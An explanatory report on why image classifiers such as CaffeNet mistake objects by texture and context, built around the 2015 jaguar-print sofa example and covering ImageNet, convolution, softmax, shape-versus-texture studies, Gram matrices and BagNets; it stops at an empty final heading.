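# Why image classifiers mistake objects by texture and context: the jaguar-print sofa and what it shows

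## The sofa photograph and how an image classifier chooses a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows, choosing from a list fixed in advance. Since about 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, programs with millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using labelled photographs. They do well on photographs like those in their training set, but they also make errors that few people would make. In many of these errors, an object has the surface of something else, or stands where something else usually stands, and the network names that other thing instead. Researchers study such errors for clues about which properties of a picture a network uses, though how reliable these clues are is disputed.

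An early and much discussed example is a photograph of a sofa with a spotted cover. In 2015 the programmer Artem Khurshudov gave it to a standard classifier, which labeled it as a big cat.

### Three spotted cats and a sofa

*Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…* (Khurshudov, 2015) begins with a picture of a leopard that an early network by Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton classified correctly. The picture was on a sheet of sample results familiar to people who followed the field. The network ranked "leopard" first with substantial confidence, far ahead of "jaguar" and "cheetah". Khurshudov could not tell the three cats apart himself and wondered how the network did it. It might have relied on body shape, jaw size or tail length. It might also have used the surroundings, since leopards often lie in trees and cheetahs live in savanna, or the animal's coat.

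The coats differ quite reliably. According to *Match the Spots!*, an identification sheet from the big-cat conservation organisation Panthera, the jaguar has large, block-like rosettes (rings of dark markings) with a darker brown interior and usually some small black spots inside. The leopard's rosettes are densely packed, and each is a cluster of small black spots around a centre that normally has none. Khurshudov adds that they are much smaller than the jaguar's. The cheetah has about 2,000 solid round or oval spots and no rosettes. A patch of fur from the flank is therefore usually enough to identify the animal, whatever its pose and even if a branch hides much of it. Some patches are less useful, because leopards have solid blotches on the lower legs and belly, and jaguars have solid spots on the head and shoulders. Still, the coat is visible in nearly every picture, while a jaw or a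 tail helps only when the picture shows it clearly.

In this report, a cue is a property of the image that carries information about the label, such as the spots on the sofa, and a feature is something the network has learned to compute from the image.

Khurshudov suspected that the coat might be the only cue the network used, and that it treated the cats as "shapeless pieces of texture". To test the pattern without the animal, he chose a plain photograph of a sofa in a big-cat print, with no added noise and nothing in front of the sofa. He gave it to CaffeNet, a pretrained network that anyone could download. His program printed the number of the highest-scoring class, 290.

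Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists the leopard as class 288, the snow leopard as 289, the jaguar as 290 and the cheetah as 293. *Caffe-Classification*, a worked example for CaffeNet, prints the network's labels in order, and the jaguar is again 290. So CaffeNet returned "jaguar" for what Khurshudov calls, from his title onwards, a leopard-print sofa. "Jaguar" may be the right name for the print. In anglerfish's thread *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears* (2015) on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, two readers remarked that the pattern is really a jaguar's. That is why the photograph is known as both the leopard-print sofa and the jaguar-print sofa.

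### The photographs behind the network

CaffeNet learned its categories from ImageNet, a collection of photographs organized by the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. The version in common use dates from a 2012 competition. According to Hugging Face, it has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training photographs, or nearly 1,300 per category, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. ImageNet's builders searched Flickr and other sites for each category, then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, check that each picture contained an example of the category.

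The workers checked whether an object was present, so a picture could also contain other objects. A photograph of a cat on a sofa can be labeled as either one. A comment on *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears* describes such a case from the sample sheet that had set Khurshudov wondering. The picture shows a dalmatian and some cherries, the network's answer is "dalmatian", and the official label is "cherry". *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption* (2024) argues that scoring against one label per picture makes networks look worse at recognition than they are.

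The list of categories is also lopsided. It has well over a hundred dog breeds and, besides the three cats above, the snow leopard, lion, tiger, lynx and cougar. A network that does well on it has to make fine distinctions between spotted coats, but far fewer between kinds of sofa.

In each small step of training, the network computes scores for a batch of photographs. The procedure compares these scores with the labels, then shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have made the right labels more probable. BVLC, the Berkeley group that released CaffeNet, published the version it had after 310,000 steps. Training tends to keep whatever computation lowers the error on the training photographs, and nobody specifies features such as paws or cushions. The training instructions from Caffe, the software library that gave the network its name, also flip photographs left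 to right at random. A sofa facing left and one facing right should therefore get similar scores, but the flips don't produce images of a sofa standing on its end.

BVLC reports that CaffeNet's first answer was right for 57.4% of the validation photographs, and that the right label was among its first five answers for 80.4%. CaffeNet was therefore often wrong about ordinary pictures in 2015, and people noticed its answer for the sofa because of the kind of mistake it was.

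### From pixels to features

CaffeNet is a close copy of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition. AlexNet has 60 million adjustable numbers, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, according to its paper's abstract, reproduced in *AlexNet PyTorch*. In the competition, the right label was not among the five guesses made by a variant of AlexNet for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

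Convolution means applying the same small grid of numbers, a filter, at every position in the image. At each position the network multiplies the numbers in the filter by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. One filter in the University of Toronto's lecture slides has 4 in the middle, −1 on each of the four sides and 0 in the corners. With the signs reversed, it becomes a crude detector of dark dots. If white pixels have the value 1 and black pixels 0, then over a plain white patch the four sides contribute 4 and the middle −4, so the sum is 0. When the middle is over a single black pixel surrounded by white, the sides still contribute 4 but the middle contributes 0, so the sum is 4. Applying the filter across a spotted cover produces a map with a high value wherever there is a dot.

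CaffeNet's filters are larger, and their values come from training. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, which move across a 227 by 227 pixel picture four pixels at a time. Each filter produces a map of 55 by 55 values.

Pooling then shrinks the maps. The network keeps only the largest value in each small window of neighbouring values. For example, it reduces 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.9. The pooled map still shows that something in that neighbourhood strongly matched a dot, but no longer exactly where, so a spot can move by a few pixels and leave the result almost unchanged.

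The next layer applies its filters to these maps instead of to pixels, so it can respond to combinations, such as several dots in a ring. The area of the picture that feeds into a single value grows with every layer. Based on the filter and step sizes, it is 11 pixels across after the first convolution and 163 pixels across after the fifth, most of the picture's width. After the last pooling step, CaffeNet has 256 maps of 6 by 6 values. The fully connected layers combine all 9,216 values to produce 1,000 numbers, one for each category.

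Khurshudov thought that a network of this design would collect matches for spots from all over the picture without representing how the animal's parts fit together. The design doesn't imply this, because a 6 by 6 grid still records roughly which features were where, and the fully connected layers could use that information. Experiments would have to show whether training leads them to do so.

### From scores to a label

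The 1,000 final numbers are called logits. They can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A formula named softmax turns them into probabilities: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of them all. For category *i* with logit *z*ᵢ,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₁₀₀₀)).

Here is the calculation for an imaginary classifier with only three categories and made-up logits:

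| Category | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| jaguar | 5 | 148.4 | 84.4% |
| leopard | 3 | 20.1 | 11.4% |
| studio couch | 2 | 7.4 | 4.2% |

The classifier outputs the category with the highest probability, here the jaguar. On real pictures the top probabilities are often closer together. For the example cat photograph that comes with Caffe, CaffeNet gives 31% to "tabby", 24% to "tiger cat", 12% to "Egyptian cat" and 10% to "red fox".

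The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the table gives −5, −7 and −8 but does not change the probabilities. A picture that matches no category well can therefore get a confident label if it matches one less badly than the others. The 84.4% is the jaguar's probability relative to the two other categories, not a measure of how much the picture resembles a jaguar.

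CaffeNet can only choose from the 1,000 categories on the ImageNet list, which has no entry for "none of these". Its probabilities always add up to 100% over those categories, so it returns one of their names even for a kind of object that is not on the list. Khurshudov contrasts this with people, who can look at a squiggle and say that it is not a digit.

The list of categories does not excuse the answer "jaguar", because it included a correct or nearly correct label for the sofa. None of the 1,000 categories is called "sofa" or "couch", although the full ImageNet collection has such a category. But number 831 is "studio couch, day bed", and a reader in anglerfish's thread pointed out that the photographs in it are of couches. Khurshudov first guessed that spotted sofas are too rare in the training photographs to make a difference, but he then also blamed the design of convolutional networks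 and did not believe that larger collections of photographs would solve the problem.

### How Khurshudov ran the test, and the other services

CaffeNet accepts only squares of 227 by 227 pixels. As *Caffe-Classification* explains, the standard program resizes the photograph, crops the centre and the four corners, adds a mirror image of each crop and averages the ten sets of predictions. The photograph is usually resized to 256 by 256, so each crop covers 79% of it. Khurshudov's code resizes it to 500 by 500, so each crop covers only 21%. If he ran the code with that setting, CaffeNet never received the whole sofa in one crop, and some crops may have contained little besides spots.

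The code in Khurshudov's post is also missing a step. Caffe loads pixels as values between 0 and 1, but CaffeNet expects values between 0 and 255, so the standard example multiplies by 255 before subtracting the average brightness of the training photographs. Without that multiplication, the code as published should give the network an almost uniformly black picture. The line may have been left out when the code was copied into the post, but readers can't check this from the post itself.

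He also didn't publish the probabilities. His program printed only the number of the winning label, so a near tie would not show. If the logit of the studio couch in the table rose from 2 to 4.9, the jaguar would fall to 49% and the couch would climb to 44%, but the printed answer would still be the jaguar.

Besides CaffeNet, Khurshudov tried the photograph on Clarifai, a commercial service whose makers had done well in the ImageNet competition, and on ImageIdentify, a function for identifying what a picture shows that Wolfram (2015) had just announced in *Wolfram Language Artificial Intelligence*. He admits that he "cheated a bit" with ImageIdentify by rotating the sofa 90 degrees, but argues that such a simple change should not alter the answer so radically. He also tried services from Microsoft and Google and reports that none of them recognized the rotated sofa, though he does not give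 their answers.

Readers of the post soon tried the picture the right way up. In anglerfish's thread, one reported that ImageIdentify called it a settee, and another got "a small sofa". Someone who had worked on ImageIdentify explained that the team had not trained it to handle large rotations, but could do so fairly easily by including couches at all angles. A reader who ran an image search found that the object was actually a dog bed.

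The test closest to Khurshudov's own used another demonstration program based on Caffe. It labelled the same photograph "studio couch, day bed", with a score of 97%.

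## What a single misclassified sofa can and cannot prove

Khurshudov went from one photograph to a claim about how convolutional networks work in general. The argument has three premises:

1. CaffeNet answered "jaguar".
2. The photograph has only the coat pattern in common with photographs of jaguars.
3. CaffeNet could have answered with a sofa label instead.

In this photograph, the pattern seems to have been enough to produce the label. Khurshudov goes further and concludes that networks like CaffeNet recognise jaguars by their spots and take no account of an object's structure or orientation. The photograph doesn't test how a network handles a jaguar's body, because there is no jaguar in it.

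### Checking the premises

The sofa label was available to CaffeNet, which chose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, including "studio couch, day bed". Using the full list also avoids a problem that *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes. Some tests count only a few chosen categories, so a network whose top answer is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat".

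The answer "jaguar" is less robust than it looks. The published code crops the photograph in a way that may have left little of the sofa's outline to offset the pattern, and another program based on Caffe answered "studio couch".

The weakest premise is that only the coat pattern links the photograph to jaguars. A big-cat print usually copies the coat's colours as well as its spots, and either could have affected the classification. Khurshudov does not report the obvious control, which is to test the same sofa in plain cloth. If CaffeNet classified that sofa as a jaguar too, the spots would not be the explanation.

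The specific wrong label is better evidence than the fact that the classifier made a mistake. CaffeNet's first answer is wrong for more than 40% of ordinary validation photographs, so one more mistake would mean little. But if its mistakes fell on the other 999 labels at random, one of the four spotted cats (jaguar, leopard, snow leopard and cheetah) would come up about once in 250 mistakes. Real mistakes are not random. They tend to land on things that look similar in some way, and on this sofa the print is by far the most likely similarity. The result arguably should not be dismissed, but it supports only limited conclusions.

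### What one picture leaves open

Khurshudov's picture shows that CaffeNet can mistake a sofa for a jaguar, but not whether it does so rarely or routinely. If a network mislabeled only 5% of sofas in big-cat prints, someone who tested one such sofa at random would still have a one-in-twenty chance of seeing the error. Khurshudov also chose his picture to expose a weakness he suspected, rather than at random.

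His trials with other services don't fill this gap, because he had rotated the sofa for ImageIdentify and apparently for some of the others. A rotated sofa lacks its usual shape cue, and this one also had an unusual surface. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) measured the effect of rotation without odd upholstery. They rendered 3D models of 17 kinds of object, including a park bench and a rocking chair, and tested 38 networks on the images. Accuracy dropped by 29.5% on average when the objects were not upright. Even the best network mistook a chair for a plough and a cannon for a harp. For the weaker networks, rotating the whole image reduced accuracy more than rotating the object against an upright background.

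People cope with rotation much better than networks do. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had people and networks choose between two names for each object. With unlimited time, people were right for 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of five networks built only for vision scored 70.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the researchers included many poses that had fooled another network, but the best of the five still reached only 82% on the remaining poses. The rotated sofa therefore does point to a real weakness with rotation, but it tells us little about coats.

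The object's size in the image also matters. A square object 200 pixels wide has 40,000 pixels of surface and an outline 800 pixels long, or 50 pixels of pattern for each pixel of outline. At half the width, the ratio falls to 25. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, trained networks on simple synthetic figures and found that the networks favoured whichever cue covered more pixels, whether it was a colour, a shape or a texture.

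They then tested ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, on pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, as large-scale tests do. In the original pictures, the texture also covered the background, and 21.4% of the decisions that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape. For the same network, this share rose to 66.3% with a white background, and to 87.7% when the researchers also halved the size of the object. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, likewise got more shape-based responses from every model they tested when they faded out the background texture.

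The sofa's print covers much more of the image than its outline does, but this doesn't justify CaffeNet's answer. A jaguar's coat also covers much more of an ordinary photograph than its outline does, so a network that relies on whatever fills the most area will often classify by the coat. But CaffeNet might label the same sofa correctly if it were smaller in the frame, which would be hard to explain if the network had no features for a sofa's shape.

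### Enough for the label, or needed for it

A condition is sufficient if it guarantees a result, and necessary if the result cannot occur without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life but clearly not sufficient for it. The sofa photograph can at most show that spots are sufficient for the label "jaguar". Testing whether they are necessary requires a picture of a jaguar without spots.

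Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, apply the distinction to pixels. A set of pixels is sufficient if the network still gives the original label when all other pixels are masked. It is necessary if masking that set alone changes the label. In both cases they look for a minimal set. Across three networks, their method needed on average only about 4% of the picture to keep the label, but about 53% to keep the network's original confidence as well. A small patch can thus be enough for the label even though much of the rest of the picture contributes to the confidence.

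In one example, masking the pixels that ResNet-50 needed to identify a colobus monkey, mainly around the muzzle, changed its answer from "colobus" to "guenon", another monkey. Spots might likewise be necessary to tell a jaguar from a cougar, but not to recognise a cat.

Whether part of an image is enough to produce a label also depends on what else is visible. In one photograph of a ladybird, a small set of pixels was enough for the right label, but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a kind of newt. The classifier labelled the whole photograph correctly. Even the modest conclusion about the sofa therefore holds only for that sofa, at that size and in those crops.

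Similarly, a strategy that would solve a task may not be the one a network uses. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, trained networks to tell closed outlines from open ones among stray lines. A network restricted to patches of 33 by 33 pixels got close to 90% right, largely by finding loose ends on short lines, even though the task seems to require following the whole outline. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 99.95%. It also did well on a variant in which the restricted network failed, so it probably didn't depend much on the loose ends. Panthera's descriptions of the coats show that spots would be enough to tell the big cats apart, but not whether CaffeNet uses anything else.

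### An invented network that uses both cues

Imagine a classifier with two categories, jaguar and sofa. The numbers are invented. The jaguar's logit gets 6 points if the picture has the spots and 3 if it has the shape of a cat, and the sofa's logit gets 4 if it has the shape of a sofa:

*z*(jaguar) = 6 × spots + 3 × cat shape

*z*(sofa) = 4 × sofa shape

Each cue counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A spotted sofa gets a logit of 6 for jaguar and 4 for sofa, so softmax gives jaguar a probability of exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(4)), or 88%. A jaguar without spots gets logits of 3 and 0, which gives jaguar a probability of 95%. This network mistakes the spotted sofa for a jaguar, yet it can recognise a jaguar from its shape alone.

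Shape even has a larger overall effect than texture. Adding spots to either object raises the jaguar logit by 6. Replacing the sofa's shape with the cat's raises the jaguar logit by 3 and lowers the sofa logit by 4, shifting the gap between them by 7. The spotted sofa is still classified as a jaguar because its spots add 6 to the jaguar logit, while its shape adds only 4 to the sofa logit.

### Four pictures that would separate the hypotheses

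A better test would show each shape with and without the pattern. The table gives the probability of "jaguar" for the network above and for two invented alternatives. One ignores the cat's shape and gives 6 points for spots. The other relies mainly on shape, giving 3 points for spots and 6 for the cat shape. The sofa shape is worth 4 points in all three.

| Picture | Spots and cat shape | Spots only | Mainly cat shape |
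|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar with spots | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Jaguar without spots | 95% | 50% | over 99% |
| Sofa with spots | 88% | 88% | 27% |
| Sofa without spots | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The spotted sofa is evidence against the network that relies mainly on the cat's shape, because that network would have called it a sofa. It cannot distinguish the other two networks, since both give 88%. The jaguar without spots can, because one network is confident and the other is tied, with no evidence for either label. The two ordinary pictures are controls. If a network called the plain sofa a jaguar, for instance, its answer for the spotted one would not be evidence about the effect of spots.

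When scoring a real classifier, "cougar" should count as evidence that the network used the cat's shape, because a jaguar without spots looks much like a cougar, which is also on the ImageNet list. The objects should be upright, the same size and in front of the same background. The experiment also needs many sofas, cats and prints, or its result will again apply to only one picture.

### Information a network encodes and information it uses

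In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that comparisons of humans and machines should separate what a system knows from superficial limits on showing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test because she misunderstands the wording of the question. CaffeNet would print 290 whether it never computed the sofa's shape, computed the shape but didn't use it, or used it but gave the spots more weight.

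Researchers can look for the missing information inside the network. They keep its numbers fixed and train a small additional program to recover some property of the picture from the network's features. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) did this for object shape, which they defined as the silhouette.

They first estimated how many of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50's last set of features carry information about shape and how many about texture. They repainted photographs in five textures, which produced pairs of images that share a shape and pairs that share a texture. If a dimension's values in the two images rise and fall together across pairs that share a shape, it carries information about shape. The same reasoning applies to texture. The method assigned 349 dimensions to shape, 692 to texture and the remaining 1,007 to neither.

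These counts are rough. The method assigned 276 shape dimensions even to a network restricted to patches 9 pixels wide, which are too small to contain the whole outline of a large object. Much of what the method counts as shape must therefore be available from small pieces of contour.

In the second, more direct experiment, Islam and colleagues trained three extra convolutional layers to mark which pixels belonged to the object, using only the frozen network's features. The score is the overlap between the marked and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over object and background, with 100 being perfect. Features from the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 79.8. Training the whole network for the task raised this only to 82.2, while a network with random weights scored 58.0. So a network trained only to name objects had encoded much of their silhouettes. Hermann, Chen and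 Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also recovered shape from the convolutional layers of AlexNet, the model CaffeNet was based on.

On the repainted photographs, however, the silhouette score fell to 45.7. When the extra layers also had to predict each pixel's category, the score was only 8.5, compared with 61.6 on ordinary photographs. Part of the silhouette information apparently depended on the objects having their normal surfaces, so one would expect it to be less reliable for an object in a strange pattern, like the sofa.

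Recovering a silhouette from a network's features does not show that the network uses it to choose a label. Features can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating such findings as hypotheses and testing them by changing the features.

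Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran both kinds of test on a vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and passes information between all of them. They had trained it to count black squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a simple program could predict the count with over 90% accuracy from the features of the patches containing objects. But replacing those features with ones from a picture with a different count didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the program predicted the count poorly, yet the same kind of replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2.

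A similar experiment could compare a spotted sofa with a spotted jaguar. Because both have spots, copying features from the network's run on the jaguar image into its run on the sofa image, one layer at a time, would show where in the network the object's shape still affects the label.

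## Texture, local shape and overall shape

The sofa's print is a texture and its outline is a shape, but many cues are harder to classify. A single rosette in the print also has an outline, and a wall of identical bottles can look like a pattern. Researchers who disagree about what networks use often define texture and shape differently, so it is hard to compare their results without knowing the definitions.

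A texture is an image region whose statistics are spatially stationary, meaning about the same everywhere in the region. On a jaguar's flank, any two patches big enough to hold a dozen rosettes have a similar share of dark pixels and similar gaps between the rosettes, so swapping the patches would change the photograph very little.

Overall shape is the arrangement of an object's contours and parts. Local shape consists of the contours and parts visible within a small patch of the image, such as an ear or one rosette. Cutting up a photograph and rearranging the pieces destroys the overall shape but largely preserves the texture and any local shape that fits inside a piece.

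### The Gram matrix

In 1962 the vision researcher Bela Julesz conjectured that counts of how often particular combinations of pixel values occur together would be enough to specify any texture. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) applied this idea to the features of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects, instead of to pixels.

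The Gram matrix of a layer has an entry for every pair of filters. To compute the entry for filters *i* and *j*, multiply the values in their maps at each position *k* and add up the products:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ

Suppose filter 1 responds to dark spots, filter 2 responds to the pale gaps between them, and the image has only four positions in a row:

| | Original order | Positions 2 and 3 swapped |
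|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 (spots) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Filter 2 (gaps) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| *G*₁₁ | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| *G*₂₂ | 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| *G*₁₂ | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

Any other order gives the same entries if the two filters' values move together, because each sum then contains the same products. If only filter 2's values moved, they could become (1, 0, 1, 0), and *G*₁₂ would rise to 2. The matrix therefore records how strongly each feature responds in total and which features respond in the same places, but not where those places are.

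In the example, this loses the difference between a row of alternating spots and gaps and a row with both spots on the left. A third filter that covers a larger area could restore it. If that filter responded wherever a spot had a gap immediately to its right, it would respond twice to the alternating row and once to the other. How much information about arrangement a Gram matrix loses therefore depends on how much of the picture each feature covers.

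Gatys and his co-authors showed this by starting with random noise and adjusting its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a photograph. Matching only the first layer gave images with little structure, but matching all layers up to the fourth pooling step gave textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. When they used a photograph that was not of a texture, small areas of it were preserved in the result, but their arrangement was not. The preserved areas grew as they matched more layers.

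This description has about 852,000 numbers, far more than the 150,528 in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, although a version with about 177,000 worked nearly as well. It doesn't need trained features. Gatys and colleagues could not produce textures from a VGG network with random filters, but *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports good results from a single layer of them. It also finds that the Gram matrix preserves local structures well when there are enough filters. A Gram matrix can therefore contain a good deal of local shape.

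The Gram matrix doesn't perfectly match the definition of texture in other ways too. The method sometimes fails on regular structures such as brick walls, even though they are about as stationary as a picture can be. It also preserves some information about position. One source picture had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box reappeared near the same corner in the new textures. The researchers traced this to features that respond only along the edges of the image, probably because the network pads each picture with zeros.

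Grouping textures by their Gram matrices also doesn't quite match how people sort them. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) used 12 networks to compute the matrices for 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds, such as "striped" and "blotchy". The pictures were then grouped into 47 clusters by how similar their matrices were. The best clusters gave about 2.7 bits of information about the human labels, compared with 5.5 for perfect agreement. Some of the shortfall may come from the clustering method, which had no labels to learn from.

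### Rosettes, bottles and silhouettes

One rosette is a local shape. A window a few pixels wide gives different statistics on the rosette's dark rim than in its brown centre, so the rosette isn't stationary. A coat with a hundred rosettes is a texture, because a larger window gives similar statistics wherever it is placed on the coat. The same pixels can therefore be correctly described as local shapes or as a texture. The coat is only approximately stationary, since its markings vary across the body.

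Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) make the same point about bottles in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Many bottles side by side are a texture, even though each bottle is an object with a shape. They describe this as "things" becoming "stuff", a phrase they take from the review *Texture and art with deep neural networks*. Some of their texture images of manufactured objects show many copies of the object, so a network that answers "bottle" may be responding to the repetition or may have recognised one of the bottles.

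A silhouette shows an object's shape without its texture. The black interior is technically a uniform texture, but it is the same for a jaguar and a sofa, so it carries no information about the label. The outline includes local shape as well as overall shape, since it shows details such as a cat's ears or a sofa's feet. A silhouette also omits contours inside the object, such as the line between two cushions, although Geirhos and colleagues count these as part of the object's shape.

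### Where three studies draw the line

Geirhos and his co-authors define texture by stationary statistics and explicitly allow it to contain small shapes. They define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. It defines shape as the information in contours and spatial arrangement, including the object's outline and the shapes of its parts. It treats colour as a third kind of cue.

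Kim and colleagues define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently in patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb. They define shape as geometric structure that doesn't repeat, whether in the whole object or in its parts. An iPod and a comic book, for instance, have nearly the same rectangular outline but different local structures inside it.

Applied to a few cases, the definitions give different answers:

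| Cue | Geirhos and colleagues | Burgert and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat of rosettes | Texture | Texture as a repeated pattern, local shape as a set of contours | Texture |
| Wall of bottles | Texture | Texture as a repeated pattern, local shape as a set of contours | Unclear, because a small patch holds only part of a bottle |
| A jaguar's ear | Shape | Local shape | Local shape |

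The disagreement matters most for the jaguar's coat, which is also the feature that matters most for the sofa. If a network recognises a jaguar by the dark rims of its rosettes, Geirhos and his co-authors would say that it used texture, while Burgert and his co-authors could say that it used local shape. Burgert and his co-authors raise this objection to the images in the earlier study. One image combines the shape of a boat with the supposed texture of a chair, but parts of chairs are still recognisable in it, so a network that labels it "chair" may have detected a chair's contours.

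Besides definitions, an experiment needs a procedure for removing one cue and leaving the others. To remove what they call global shape, Burgert and colleagues cut a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the pieces. To remove local shape, they use a 6 by 6 grid. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the pieces are about 75 and 37 pixels across. A rosette 5 pixels wide usually survives both shuffles, so in practice it counts as texture. If the camera is closer and the same rosette is 60 pixels wide, the finer shuffle cuts it up, so it counts as local shape.

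The researchers acknowledge that these properties are continuous and depend on each other, and that their procedures weaken a cue without removing it. This seems unavoidable, and it means that claims about "texture" are easier to interpret when they are based on patches of a known size.

### Recognising objects without their overall shape

Several experiments have tested how well a program can classify pictures with little or no access to the arrangement of their parts. In one, Gatys and colleagues computed Gram matrices for the ImageNet photographs and trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted entries, to name the object from the matrix alone. With matrices from the last pooling layer of VGG-19, the right label was among the top five answers for 87.7% of the validation photographs, compared with 88.6% for the complete network.

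The experiment shows that the classifier hardly needs the positions of the final features, but it doesn't show that those features are local. Based on the filter and pooling sizes, a value in that last layer draws on an area 268 pixels wide, which is more than the whole 224-pixel picture, so a feature there could respond to a complete cat. The Gram matrix would discard the cat's position but still record that the network had detected a cat. The result therefore doesn't establish that texture is nearly enough to solve ImageNet, although Geirhos and his co-authors cite it as a hint in that direction.

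Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, limited how much of the picture each feature could cover. Their networks, BagNets, are named after the older bag-of-words method, which classifies documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters. Since a 1 by 1 filter doesn't combine neighbouring positions, each feature, even in the last layer, depends only on a small square of pixels.

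A BagNet classifies a picture in four steps:

1. It computes 2,048 features for each small patch, with no information from outside that patch.
2. A linear classifier turns the features of each patch into 1,000 scores, one per category.
3. The network averages each category's scores over all patches, which gives the logits.
4. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Here is how this might go for a picture with four patches and two categories, with invented scores:

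| Patch | Jaguar | Studio couch |
|---|---|---|
| Spots | 6 | 1 |
| Spots | 6 | 1 |
| Spots | 6 | 1 |
| End of an armrest | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3 |

Softmax gives the jaguar a probability of 82%. The armrest patch is stronger evidence than any single patch of spots, but there is only one armrest patch. With two armrest patches and two spotted ones, the averages would be 3 for the jaguar and 5 for the couch, so the answer would be couch. The order of the patches makes no difference. A BagNet could therefore make Khurshudov's mistake for the reason he suspected.

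Geirhos and colleagues report the following top-5 accuracies on ImageNet, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the first five:

| Network | Patch width in pixels | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% |

Brendel and Bethge give slightly higher figures for the two larger sizes, 80.5% and 87.6%. The 70% score is remarkable for patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which cover less than 0.2% of a 224-pixel picture, and 17-pixel patches are enough to match AlexNet. But the top-5 score makes the gap to ResNet-50 look small. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that BagNet-33's first answer is right for 61.3% of the pictures. Geirhos and his co-authors report 76.1% for ResNet-50.

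For flamingos, the patches that count most for a BagNet show beaks, which are local shapes. For typewriters, they show keys, which could be called either texture or local shape. Much of the evidence for the tench, a large fish, comes from human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. Only some of this evidence is texture in the sense of a stationary pattern. BagNets show that small patches are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet, but this does not show that texture is enough.

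A small demonstration with leopards comes closer to testing texture itself. In *One-shot Texture Segmentation*, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2018) trained a network to mark every part of a picture that has the same texture as a sample patch. Its training pictures were collages of textures, without whole animals. The researchers then used a bag-of-features model to pick the 100 most informative patches, each 32 by 32 pixels, for leopards and for four other ImageNet categories: salamanders, zebras, monarch butterflies and hedgehogs. They classified a picture as a leopard if leopard texture covered more than 30% of it.

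This rule scored 85% on the test set, compared with around 70% for a linear model on the raw pixel values. So a leopard's coat can identify it without the legs, head or tail, at least among these five animals. None of the other four has a similar coat, and telling a leopard from a jaguar would be much harder. The 85% is also hard to judge without knowing the proportion of leopards in the test set. If all five animals were equally common, a program that never answered "leopard" would be right 80% of the time, although the linear model's lower score suggests a more even split.

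### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets

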